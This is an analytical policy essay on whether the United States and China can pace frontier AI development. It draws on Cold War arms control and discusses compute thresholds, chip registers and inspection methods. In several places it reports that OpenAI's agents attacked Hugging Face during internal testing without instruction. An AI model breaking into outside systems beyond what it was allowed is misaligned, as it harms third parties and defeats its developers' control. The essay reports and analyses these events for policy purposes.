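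On 27 September 1991, five weeks after hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from around the world and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships. He also took American bombers off alert and asked Gorbachev to do the same. Eight days later, on 5 October, Gorbachev announced very similar measures and added a one-year halt to nuclear testing. The two countries took thousands of warheads out of service, although nobody outside Russia ever confirmed how many warheads Russia destroyed.

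### Why some of them worked

A government can hide a germ factory in a research institute but not a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* makes this point about the 1963 test ban treaty, which did not cover underground tests because nobody could reliably detect them from a distance.

The 1958 test moratorium collapsed even though each side could see that the other was not testing in the atmosphere. Washington could not see that Moscow was preparing to resume. In 1991, restraint did not require full visibility, as neither side could count the warheads the other destroyed.

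The rival's own interests seem to have mattered more. In 1991 Gorbachev had good reason to collect the small nuclear weapons scattered across a country that was breaking apart, and Bush wanted him to succeed. In 1961 Khrushchev no longer had an interest in restraint, because he faced a crisis over Berlin and an American lead in missiles, and his weapons designers wanted to test. Kennedy's negotiators turned a shared interest into a treaty while it lasted, which Eisenhower's had failed to do in more than two years of talks.

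### The domestic safeguards of 2023

Kissinger and Allison wanted the United States to start with a national commission and mandatory safeguards for its own AI companies. Domestic rules can also work as a first step in Osgood's sense, because a rival government can read and copy them. President Biden issued an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, seventeen days after their article appeared, though his officials had been working on it for months. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

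| Proposal of 2023 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **National commission** | A House bill of 2023 did not pass | No counterpart proposed |
| **Monitoring of training compute** | Biden's order made developers report very large training runs; Trump revoked it in January 2025 | No known duty to report runs above a set size |
| **Stress tests before release** | Biden's order made developers share safety test results; since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk | Since August 2023, public services that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register |

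New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy, so the state rules might not last either. By November 2026 no federal law had replaced Biden's order, and the head of one of the largest AI companies was still proposing an outline for one.

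China has arguably kept more of what Kissinger and Allison asked for. But its rule took effect two months before their article appeared, so it was not a response to American restraint. The rule's tests mostly concern political and other banned content, so a model could pass them and still help someone make a virus. China has since written AI risk monitoring and safety assessment into its cybersecurity law. The Bulgarian news site Vesti reports that Chinese leaders treat domestic security rules and international competition as entirely separate and are not ready to accept outside limits on AI development.

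### The companies stop and start

In 2026 most of the new restraint came from American companies. OpenAI said on 18 August, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company held its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, and Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for October.

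These pauses were responses to accidents. A company that stops because its agents are misbehaving is mainly protecting itself, and none of the pauses came with an invitation for China to do the same.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a more deliberate attempt on 12 September. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies had already signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that a more capable swarm with the faults of OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage. In 2023 he had seen little point in a slowdown because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he wrote that an extra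 year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match it, and Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

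Between the two American companies, this worked much as Osgood had hoped. One took a limited, reversible step, and its rival promised the same within days. By November, evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). But letting in evaluators is a much smaller concession than slowing down, and neither company offered to slow down alone.

Anthropic's earlier safety policy committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This follows the familiar logic of a race, and it leaves the commitment weakest when competitors are close, which is when developers are most likely to rush.

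Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself at all. He points out that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a great deal to gain from whatever rules it proposed. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. That is a good reason to set the limits in law, and in his November essay Amodei also calls for legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

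### The conditions about China

Amodei does not want American companies to slow down alone while Chinese developers are free to continue, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He wants the United States to keep restricting chips and chipmaking equipment, stop theft of its models, and prevent distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. He argues that a wider American lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits later. Negotiations would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A mutual speed limit on self-improving AI could follow. He considers a full pause unlikely because it would be very hard to verify.

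The narrow agreements are sensible, since both countries would want them anyway. The rest of the plan is hard to combine with an appeal for Chinese restraint. Osgood told governments to keep their strength while they made concessions, but he did not tell them to increase pressure at the same time. In the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would even look like while Washington restricted China's access to compute. The New Indian Express makes a related criticism using the race model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a country that is behind stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe. The newspaper counts three paragraphs on chips in Amodei's essay and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

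Amodei could reply that a lead gives Washington something to offer. The Soviet Union did not negotiate seriously about missile defence until the United States had announced its own system. But by then Moscow was close to parity and getting closer. If China expects to fall further behind for five years, it has little reason to think that waiting will improve the terms, and it may also conclude that Washington will never need to offer any.

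### How both governments answered

Trump rejected the call for a slowdown the next day. He said the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. Two weeks later he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News and the Associated Press reported. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It sets no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI, so signing it did not contradict Trump's opposition to a slowdown.

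Beijing was equally dismissive. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. The Global Times, a state newspaper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". Two days before Guo's statement, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had published an article calling for a better system to manage AI security risks. Beijing was therefore acknowledging the dangers of AI while refusing to slow down on terms that an American company had written, with chip controls attached.

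No leading Chinese developer is known to have announced a pause in response. That week, the hosts of ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* discussed whether China would slow down too, and described the developers Zhipu and Moonshot as still "turning the crank". Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in a blog post translated in ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* that if he held up his own company's training, other companies' models would advance anyway, so he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race". American developers make a similar argument about China. Liu also compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. DeepSeek did not endorse the post and is not known to have asked him to remove it.

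Liu's comparison is grotesque, but it shows how badly the invitation had gone wrong. In May Anthropic had argued, in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. A Chinese engineer who had read that was unlikely to take the same company's proposal for a slower race at face value. According to ChinaTalk, political analysts in Beijing tend to use balance sheets and opinion polls to explain such statements, and often look for a coordinated plan against China.

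### What a company's pause can tell a rival

A company's pause is weak evidence of what the US government will do. When Kennedy promised not to test, he commanded the people who would have carried out the tests. Altman and Amodei can't stop each other's training runs, let alone Google's or the Pentagon's projects. In September, companies called for restraint and the president refused it within a day of each other, and Beijing reasonably went by what the president said.

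China would also have trouble confirming that a pause took place. The New Indian Express notes that, from outside, a data centre training a new model looks like one answering customers' questions. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but American developers often keep their best models to themselves for months. A late release could mean a pause, a failed training run or a model that the company prefers to use in secret. Embedded evaluators could establish whether a pause took place, but only for those who trust them. METR, the best known, is American, so its findings would do little to reassure Beijing.

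A pause in AI training is easy to reverse, as Osgood recommended, but the speed at which it can be reversed is a problem. The Soviet Union needed months to prepare for its 1961 nuclear tests. OpenAI could restart a training run in days if it had kept the chips and data ready, and a Chinese observer would have no warning.

### Whether restraint gives away the lead

Dossier's newsletter article *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* argues against restraint on the grounds that nobody could check Chinese compliance with a pacing agreement. Such an agreement, it says, would slow down only the United States and amount to "unilateral technological disarmament". It compares this to the Paris climate agreement, in which America promised early cuts and China let its emissions keep rising. The comparison partly undercuts the argument, because the United States has withdrawn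 from the Paris agreement twice, so a promise of that kind can hardly bind it. Still, withdrawing from an agreement is easier than making up lost time, so a slowdown would set the United States back even if it later withdrew.

How much the United States would lose by holding back depends on why China keeps up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the leading American developers have 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. On past trends, this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese developers recover about half of it through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. ChinaTalk adds that followers also benefit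 from published research, cheaper second-hand training data and stolen secrets, so Chinese developers would have less to draw on if American ones slowed down.

A sixteenfold advantage in compute is four doublings, so by a rough calculation each doubling is worth a little over three months. If American developers gave up three-quarters of their compute, they would lose two doublings, and the advantage from compute would shrink from 13 months to six and a half. America would keep a lead of about three months if distillation still recovered half of that, but no lead if distillation recovered a fixed six and a half months. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would remove a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it, which seems right for moderate cuts but doubtful for deep ones.

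A more serious problem is that the estimate is based on how AI improved when people did most of the research, and Amodei wants to slow down mainly because that is changing. If automated research speeds up progress as much as he fears, a Chinese developer that used it freely while American developers held back could gain ground much faster than the past trend suggests.

ChinaTalk also considers longer delays before release. If American companies held each new model back for another six months, Chinese developers would be learning from models six months older, and the gap might stay the same or grow. But delaying release does little about the danger behind the 2026 pauses, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing.

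By comparison, a two-week pause would use up only about a fifteenth of a seven-month lead. A company that stops for two weeks probably worries more about American competitors, who may be only weeks behind, than about DeepSeek. A federal rule that applied to every American developer would remove most of that worry without any agreement with China. Companies may not be able to agree to pause together on their own, because competition law restricts what rivals can agree on, so Amodei's second step needs the government's help.

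### Safeguards that pay for themselves

Nixon's 1969 decision to give up biological weapons failed to restrain the Soviet Union, but few American officials came to regret it. His advisers considered the weapons unreliable in battle and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons, and they worried that poorer states would copy an American programme. Giving them up therefore made sense whatever the Soviet Union did. The secret Soviet programme was dangerous, but keeping American biological weapons would not have removed that danger.

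Fist, Khan and colleagues apply a similar test to AI in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They are unsure whether slowing AI down would do more good than harm, so they look for measures that have few drawbacks, or bring clear benefits, even if the worst risks never appear. The measures must also not put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. Their recommendations include giving the government a better view of automated AI research, developing ways to verify agreements, and helping society recover from AI-driven disruptions. Better security for AI models would also pass this test, because it keeps them from both terrorists and Chinese spies.

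One of their seven areas is extending the American lead over China, so Beijing will not see the whole list as restraint. A safeguard that benefits the country adopting it also proves little about good intentions, since even a hostile government would adopt it. This matters less than it might seem. Kennedy gave up tests he had not planned to hold soon, and Bush withdrew weapons that had lost most of their purpose in Europe. Moscow still reciprocated both times, because it could see what they had done and wanted much the same thing.

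Washington could try this with biological weapons. It could require every American developer to test whether new frontier models can help someone make dangerous viruses. It could publish the rule and a summary of the results, keep the hazardous details secret, and announce that it would review the rule after a year based on what China had done. American companies would lose very little time, and Americans would be safer even if Beijing ignored the offer. Beijing could match the rule by adding one test to the registration system it already runs.

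## Whether limits on AI could be checked

Henry A. Kissinger and Graham Allison wrote that nuclear weapons, unlike AI, were "physical objects and thus countable". Nobody can count software, but companies train the largest models on tens of thousands of chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town, and inspectors could count the chips and the buildings. Whether those counts would be enough to verify an agreement depends on what the two governments want to limit.

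### How the Cold War rivals counted missiles

In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit the site, but they could also spy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The talks on a full ban failed, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

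The 1972 agreements on missiles and missile defences did not require on-site inspections. Each side monitored the other with its own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide what they were meant to observe. Missile silos take months to build and cannot move, so each side could count them from satellite images, but the images did not show how many warheads a missile carried. Under the second SALT treaty, once a country had tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying several. This overstated some forces, but both sides could observe the flight tests on which the rule relied.

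Regular on-site inspection began in 1988 under the INF Treaty. American inspectors spent the next 13 years outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, checking vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Under New START, the two countries exchanged lists of their missiles and bombers twice a year, gave each one an identifying code and reported when it moved. Each country could inspect the other up to 18 times a year at short notice. At a missile base, the inspectors picked a missile, and the crew covered its warheads and then opened its nose, so that the inspectors could count the warheads without seeing their design.

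Those covers dealt with a problem that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider a major obstacle to arms control. An inspector who sees enough to confirm compliance may also see something that would help his own country win a war. Daley compares missile silos, which are easy to recognise and have one purpose, with a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large AI data centre falls between them because it is easy to see but might, in a single week, serve commercial customers, train a new model and do secret work for an intelligence agency.

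Political trust can fail even when verification methods work. New START inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic and never resumed. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine.

### When arms control succeeds

Governments must first want a limit. Lamberth and Scharre argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that whether they do depends on how useful a weapon is compared with how horrible or destabilising it seems. Most states have given up poison gas because it is less useful than nuclear weapons, even though nuclear weapons are far more terrible.

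Lamberth and Scharre list four conditions that make a limit feasible. The rule must be clear, states must be able to keep it, they must be able to check that others are keeping it, and few countries should have to agree to it. They find that legal status matters much less than the fear that a rival will respond to a violation in kind.

AI does poorly on most of these tests. Armed forces expect it to be very valuable, and there is no agreed definition of it. Lamberth and Scharre compare a ban on all military AI to a nineteenth-century ban on industrialisation. A narrower rule would be clearer, but a state might break it by accident. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and both countries abandoned the restraint they had shown in bombing cities. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, so a rule about what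 AI systems may do could fail in the same way.

The number of countries involved is more encouraging, because the United States and China lead the development of the most capable models. But models spread once they are finished. Lamberth and Scharre report that developers released open equivalents of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, within 14 months.

Checking is the hardest condition to meet. A missile that chooses its own target can look exactly like one that does not, and a government can change the software after the inspectors leave. Lamberth and Scharre suggest four responses:

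- inspect the software and monitor it continuously for changes;
- limit something visible instead, for example by banning all small armed drones, however clever they are;
- make rules about visible behaviour, such as how an unmanned ship approaches other ships;
- control the chips and computing power that AI needs.

Only the first and last apply to a frontier model, which has no physical form to measure and operates mostly out of sight. Controlling chips is more promising because replacing a data centre takes longer than updating a program.

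### What the arithmetic makes visible

Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. A high-end chip such as Nvidia's H100 can deliver about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of its theoretical maximum. At that rate, one chip would need 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or nearly 8,000 years, to perform 10²⁶ operations, so a developer needs many chips to finish in a practical amount of time.

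*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes what sites of different sizes look like from outside. The table combines these descriptions with the time each site would need for runs of 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations.

| Chips | Time for 10²⁶ | Time for 10²⁴ | Power | What gives the site away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100,000** | 29 days | 7 hours | 100 MW | Its size and power supply |
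| **10,000** | 289 days | 3 days | 10 MW | Cooling equipment far too large for the building |
| **1,000** | 8 years | 29 days | 1 MW | Little, since hospitals have similar cooling |
| **100** | 79 years | 289 days | 0.1 MW | Almost nothing, since it fits in a 12-metre container |

A limit of 10²⁶ operations is fairly easy to police, because anyone who wants to break it within a year needs about 8,000 chips, a cluster close to the smallest that satellites can detect. A limit of 10²⁴ is harder to police, because chips in a container behind a warehouse could break it in under ten months. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that four set explicit limits on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The strictest would also monitor groups of chips as small as 16 H100s.

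The American defence think tank NIPP (2026) objects that nobody can count and cap a general-purpose technology. This is a good reason not to treat AI models like missiles. But NIPP also describes a competition over inputs such as computing power and chip factories, which inspectors could count.

### What the arithmetic misses

A developer could split a large training run between sites. Ten sites with 10,000 chips each could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month if the connections between them were good enough. If the chips were spread over a hundred sites of 1,000 each, no site would stand out. Slow connections would waste some computing power, but better training methods can reduce the waste. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) therefore recommends tracking chips rather than data centres.

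Training methods also become more efficient. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computing power needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. If frontier models improved at the same rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take 10²⁵ in two and a half years and 10²⁴ in five. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit to cover the same dangerous capabilities, and within a few years the sites they needed to monitor would be too small to find.

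A limit on training also does not affect existing models. Daley notes that a model can gain new abilities by using more computing power on each problem, without a new training run. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in a test, so a cap on training would not have stopped them.

Many military uses need very little computing power. A drone can recognise a tank with an onboard chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on work that uses thousands of high-end chips for months, and acknowledges that small models may often be enough for narrow military purposes.

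Training limits are suited to preventing a country from secretly building a much more powerful general model, but they are nearly useless against drone swarms.

### How an inspection would run

An inspection regime would start with a register of chips. New chips would be the easiest to register because so few companies can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, only three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. They would also need access to China's own chip factories, or the register would miss a growing number of chips.

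Chips already in use are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace most of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for. That is only 5% of the total, but ten times as many chips as the 29-day run requires. To rule out a hidden group of 10,000 by counting alone, a register would have to cover 99.95% of the world's chips. These figures overstate the danger, because the missing chips probably belong to many owners.

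China has a particular reason to refuse. A complete register would show Washington which chips had reached China in spite of American export controls.

Inspectors would then compare the register with actual buildings. Satellites can do some of this without anyone's permission. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program that recognises data centres in satellite images, and in his test it found all those above 10 megawatts but missed the four smaller ones. Electricity records are of limited use because aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power day and night. At sites a country had declared, inspectors could count the chips and install cameras and power meters. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a government would find it difficult to hide a site with 100,000 chips, but that nobody could fully rule out even one that large.

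Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing, and secrecy matters most at this stage. A company will not let a foreign government copy its model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable into or out of the data centre. The device turns each piece of traffic into a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the data. The inspectors receive only the hashes. The company keeps the data and can monitor the line to the inspectors to confirm that nothing else is leaving.

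Later the inspectors pick hashes at random. For each one, the company sends the original data to a secure facility, which checks that the data matches the hash, reruns the work and tells the inspectors whether the company described it honestly. The inspectors can therefore check the company's claims without seeing its data, just as the covers on New START warheads let inspectors count the warheads without seeing their design.

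Inspectors can detect large-scale misreporting with fairly few random checks. If a company has misreported a fraction *p* of its records, the chance that *k* checks will catch at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. With 3,200 checks, inspectors have a 96% chance of catching a company that misreports one record in a thousand, however many records there are. If it misreports only one in ten thousand, the chance falls to 27%. Inspectors would therefore need many more checks to catch a company that smuggled out its results in very small pieces.

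The device is supposed to stop anyone from sending the results of a secret training run out of the building through the cables. It would not stop the run itself, and guards would still have to make sure nobody carried the results out on a disk. Rerunning AI work exactly is another unsolved problem, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on the same kind of chip.

Cryptography might make some of the reruns unnecessary. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which a developer commits to a model's weights, which fixes them without publishing them. The developer then answers questions about selected steps of a calculation, and the inspector checks the answers against the commitment. However, the inspector has to know how the model's parts connect, which many developers also keep secret.

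People who know about a violation can report what instruments miss. If 200 people know about a secret training run and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If only 20 people know, it is 18%. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple enough to start now, but note that success depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. An engineer in China would take a much greater risk by talking to American inspectors than most of these schemes assume. Interviews and spying can add evidence, but a government may not be able to show others what its spies find.

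### What exists so far

| Method | State of development in 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Satellite search for large sites** | In use |
| **National intelligence** | In use, with unclear results against hidden AI work |
| **Whistleblower programmes and interviews** | Could start quickly, with uncertain results |
| **Recognising data centres automatically** | Prototype, reliable only above about 10 MW |
| **Security features in chips** | Some are common, but not yet secure enough to convince a rival |
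| **International chip register** | Proposed, though researchers have traced most owners |
| **Hashing a data centre's traffic** | Detailed design without a working device |
| **Checking declared work against power use** | Proposed, with technical problems unsolved |

Baker and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about combining these methods. They describe six largely independent layers: chips, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. A country that evaded one layer would still face the others. But they expect that a capable state could get around the layers that depend on chips and devices until engineers make substantial progress.

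Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that a government that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught. Suppose inspectors have a 95% chance of catching a secret run at a declared site and a 30% chance of finding a hidden site. The government will build the hidden site, so the regime's chance of catching it is 30%. They find that existing proposals focus more on declared sites than on hidden ones, which seems backwards if governments are more likely to cheat at hidden sites. They add that finding hidden sites may also be the area where progress is hardest.

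Inspectors would also have to work quickly. If a dispute over access lasts a month, a developer with 100,000 chips can finish a training run and copy the model before inspectors get in. Inspectors who find a missile late can still supervise its destruction, but nobody can prove that every copy of a model is gone.

Better monitoring tools may not make agreement easier. Daley argues that AI good at spotting a forbidden run will also be good at working out a laboratory's schedule or a country's reserves of computing power from the same data. The inspected country will therefore want to hand over less, which leaves more doubt. Opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections. He recommends that inspectors be able to show exactly what they collected and kept. This would slow the cycle, but intelligence agencies would still draw their own conclusions.

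### What Washington and Beijing could check first

The official talks are far from this stage. Even the incident channel was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Neither government has publicly proposed a limit on training runs.

The United States and China could begin by each declaring its data centres above 100 megawatts and updating the list twice a year. Each would check the other's list by satellite, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missile silos in 1972. Neither would have to admit inspectors or slow its AI development. The list would reveal little about most American sites, because Epoch AI already maps many of them from building permits and satellite images. It would reveal more about China, so Beijing might want something in return.

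Daley describes a more demanding next step, in which both countries would declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let monitors watch it. Neither would have to accept a cap, but each would get warning of what the other was building, which is worth having if both expect the competition to continue for years. A country that expected a short lead to become permanent would have no reason to give that warning.

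Engineers from both countries could test the instruments together before their governments negotiate such a rule. Each government could offer one commercial data centre with no military work in it. One team would try to hide a training run, and the other would try to find it and report what else it had learned. An international group of scientists spent two decades testing methods for detecting nuclear explosions before governments used them in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Governments won't have that much time with AI, but a first trial might take only months.

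Each government could also collect more information at home. The analyst Poe Zhao, interviewed for The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, says Chinese regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services. But no Chinese rule gives an independent evaluator continuing access during development, which Anthropic has offered voluntarily. Such records would help a government answer its rival's questions, but the rival would still have to decide whether to believe them. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

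### Why human control is harder to check

A promise to keep people in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons is far harder to check than a limit on data centres, though it looks like a much smaller commitment. Lamberth and Scharre give restrictions on AI in nuclear command as an example of a rule that a rival probably could not see being followed. A program that gives a launch order could run on an ordinary computer, without special chips or unusual cooling. The Soviet Union built Perimeter with the electronics of the early 1980s.

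The methods for protecting commercial secrets would not help much with nuclear launch software, because no government would send that software to a secure facility to be rerun. Logs also could not show whether an officer had made a decision or just approved the machine's advice.

The wider understanding Bessent described after Shenzhen has the same weakness. He named no way to check it in the remarks The Straits Times reported.

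Governments could instead limit something visible, as the INF Treaty did by banning a whole class of missiles, including those with conventional warheads. If a country stored some of its warheads away from its missiles, people would have to bring them together before a launch, even if a computer ordered one. China long kept most of its warheads this way, and satellites might see the vehicles that move them. But this would be a much larger concession than the Lima promise, because a country that fears a surprise attack wants its missiles ready to fire.

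## Keeping AI from spreading and building a wider regime

Two hostile governments can agree to keep missiles from a third country sooner than they can agree to limit their own, because only limits on their own missiles risk leaving one weaker than the other. Kissinger and Allison call Washington and Moscow "duopolists" because each was worse off whenever another state got the bomb. They see a similar opening for the United States and China to stop dangerous AI from spreading, even if neither will yet accept limits on its own models.

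The argument is weaker when the third country is an ally of one of the two powers. In the early 1960s the United States proposed a NATO fleet of nuclear-armed ships with mixed crews, partly so that West Germany would not want a bomb of its own. The Soviet Union thought the fleet would give West Germany some control over nuclear weapons and would not sign a non-proliferation treaty that allowed it. The United States had effectively dropped the idea by the end of 1966.

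### A treaty that two rivals drafted

In August 1967 the American and Soviet delegations in Geneva submitted identical drafts of what became the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without the bomb then bargained for something in return for forgoing it. The final text recognised their right to civilian nuclear technology and promised them help with it. They also wanted the nuclear powers to disarm, but got only a commitment to negotiate about disarmament in good faith, which Gibbons (2021) describes as a "watered down" response.

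In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman argue that the treaty needed both threats and rewards. The superpowers had to coerce some states, which took so many resources that it was feasible only because most of the others joined willingly. The superpowers also had to act together. If the United States had stopped its allies from building bombs while the Soviet Union helped its own, the United States would have ended up with the weaker alliance.

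A state could also give up the bomb more easily if it expected the superpowers to stop its neighbours too, as the historian Hal Brands stresses in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017). But the United States failed to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, and then pressed them to keep their weapons hidden and untested. Even so, *Durable institution under fire* counts more than 30 states that explored getting nuclear weapons, and only nine have them today.

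Another historian in the forum, Leopoldo Nuti, thinks Coe and Vaynman understate the importance of nuclear parity and of Soviet fears about West Germany. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a similar view from Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. If they are right, the United States and China may be trying to agree too early, since each still hopes to lead. But the treaty came four years before the first limits on American and Soviet arsenals, so the superpowers did not have to agree fully about their own forces first.

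### What other countries would want

Most countries gave up very little under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, because they could not build a nuclear bomb or did not want one. A government that renounced advanced AI would give up something its hospitals, companies and armed forces want. An AI agreement would therefore have to ban particular dangerous capabilities and help countries get access to the others.

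| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | A possible AI bargain |
|---|---|---|
| **Other countries give up** | Nuclear weapons | Models that greatly help someone make a virus or attack a power grid |
| **They receive** | Civilian nuclear technology | Chips, training and access to strong models |
| **Inspectors check** | Civilian nuclear material | Large data centres and tests before release |
| **The leading powers promise** | Not to pass weapons on, and to negotiate about disarmament | Not to pass such models on, and to negotiate about their own |

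Several proposals fill in parts of the right-hand column. O'Keefe models his "Chips for Peace" on Atoms for Peace, the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology. *Sharing the AI Windfall* describes the plan as a coalition, probably led by the United States, that would regulate AI at home, keep harmful capabilities from spreading and share the benefits among its members. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would restrict the most advanced chips to participating countries.

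Chips are a reward that governments want. The first phase of a 2025 deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia allowed Humain, a state-backed company, to buy 18,000 of Nvidia's latest chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). But the same chips can run a hospital's diagnostic model or train a model that designs pathogens. Civilian nuclear help could also be put to harmful use. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

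Leading countries could instead offer access to models over the internet, which would let providers watch for misuse and cut off dangerous users. It would also let Washington cut off a whole country during a tariff dispute. Other governments would therefore want firm guarantees of continued access, or would prefer models they could download and run themselves.

### Whether only two powers count

Kissinger and Allison were right in 2023 that only American and Chinese companies could train the most capable models, and this is still broadly true. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada make useful models but do not lead. Other countries can narrow the gap by buying chips. If each ran at the speed of an H100, Humain's 18,000 chips would need a little over five months for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and newer chips would need less time. But the Carnegie Endowment judged that 18,000 chips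 would not threaten the American lead. A company also needs people who know how to use the chips.

The two-power premise is much weaker for using AI than for training it. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone with the hardware can run it, and further training can remove its safeguards. Chinese developers publish many of their best models, and people have downloaded the country's open models more than 10 billion times, according to WAM's *Chinese President calls for equitable global AI governance* (2026). On average, Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months. If China's open models are not much further behind, a dangerous ability that first appears in an American model could be available to anyone with the hardware within a year. Even the Soviet Union, a superpower, needed four years to match the American bomb.

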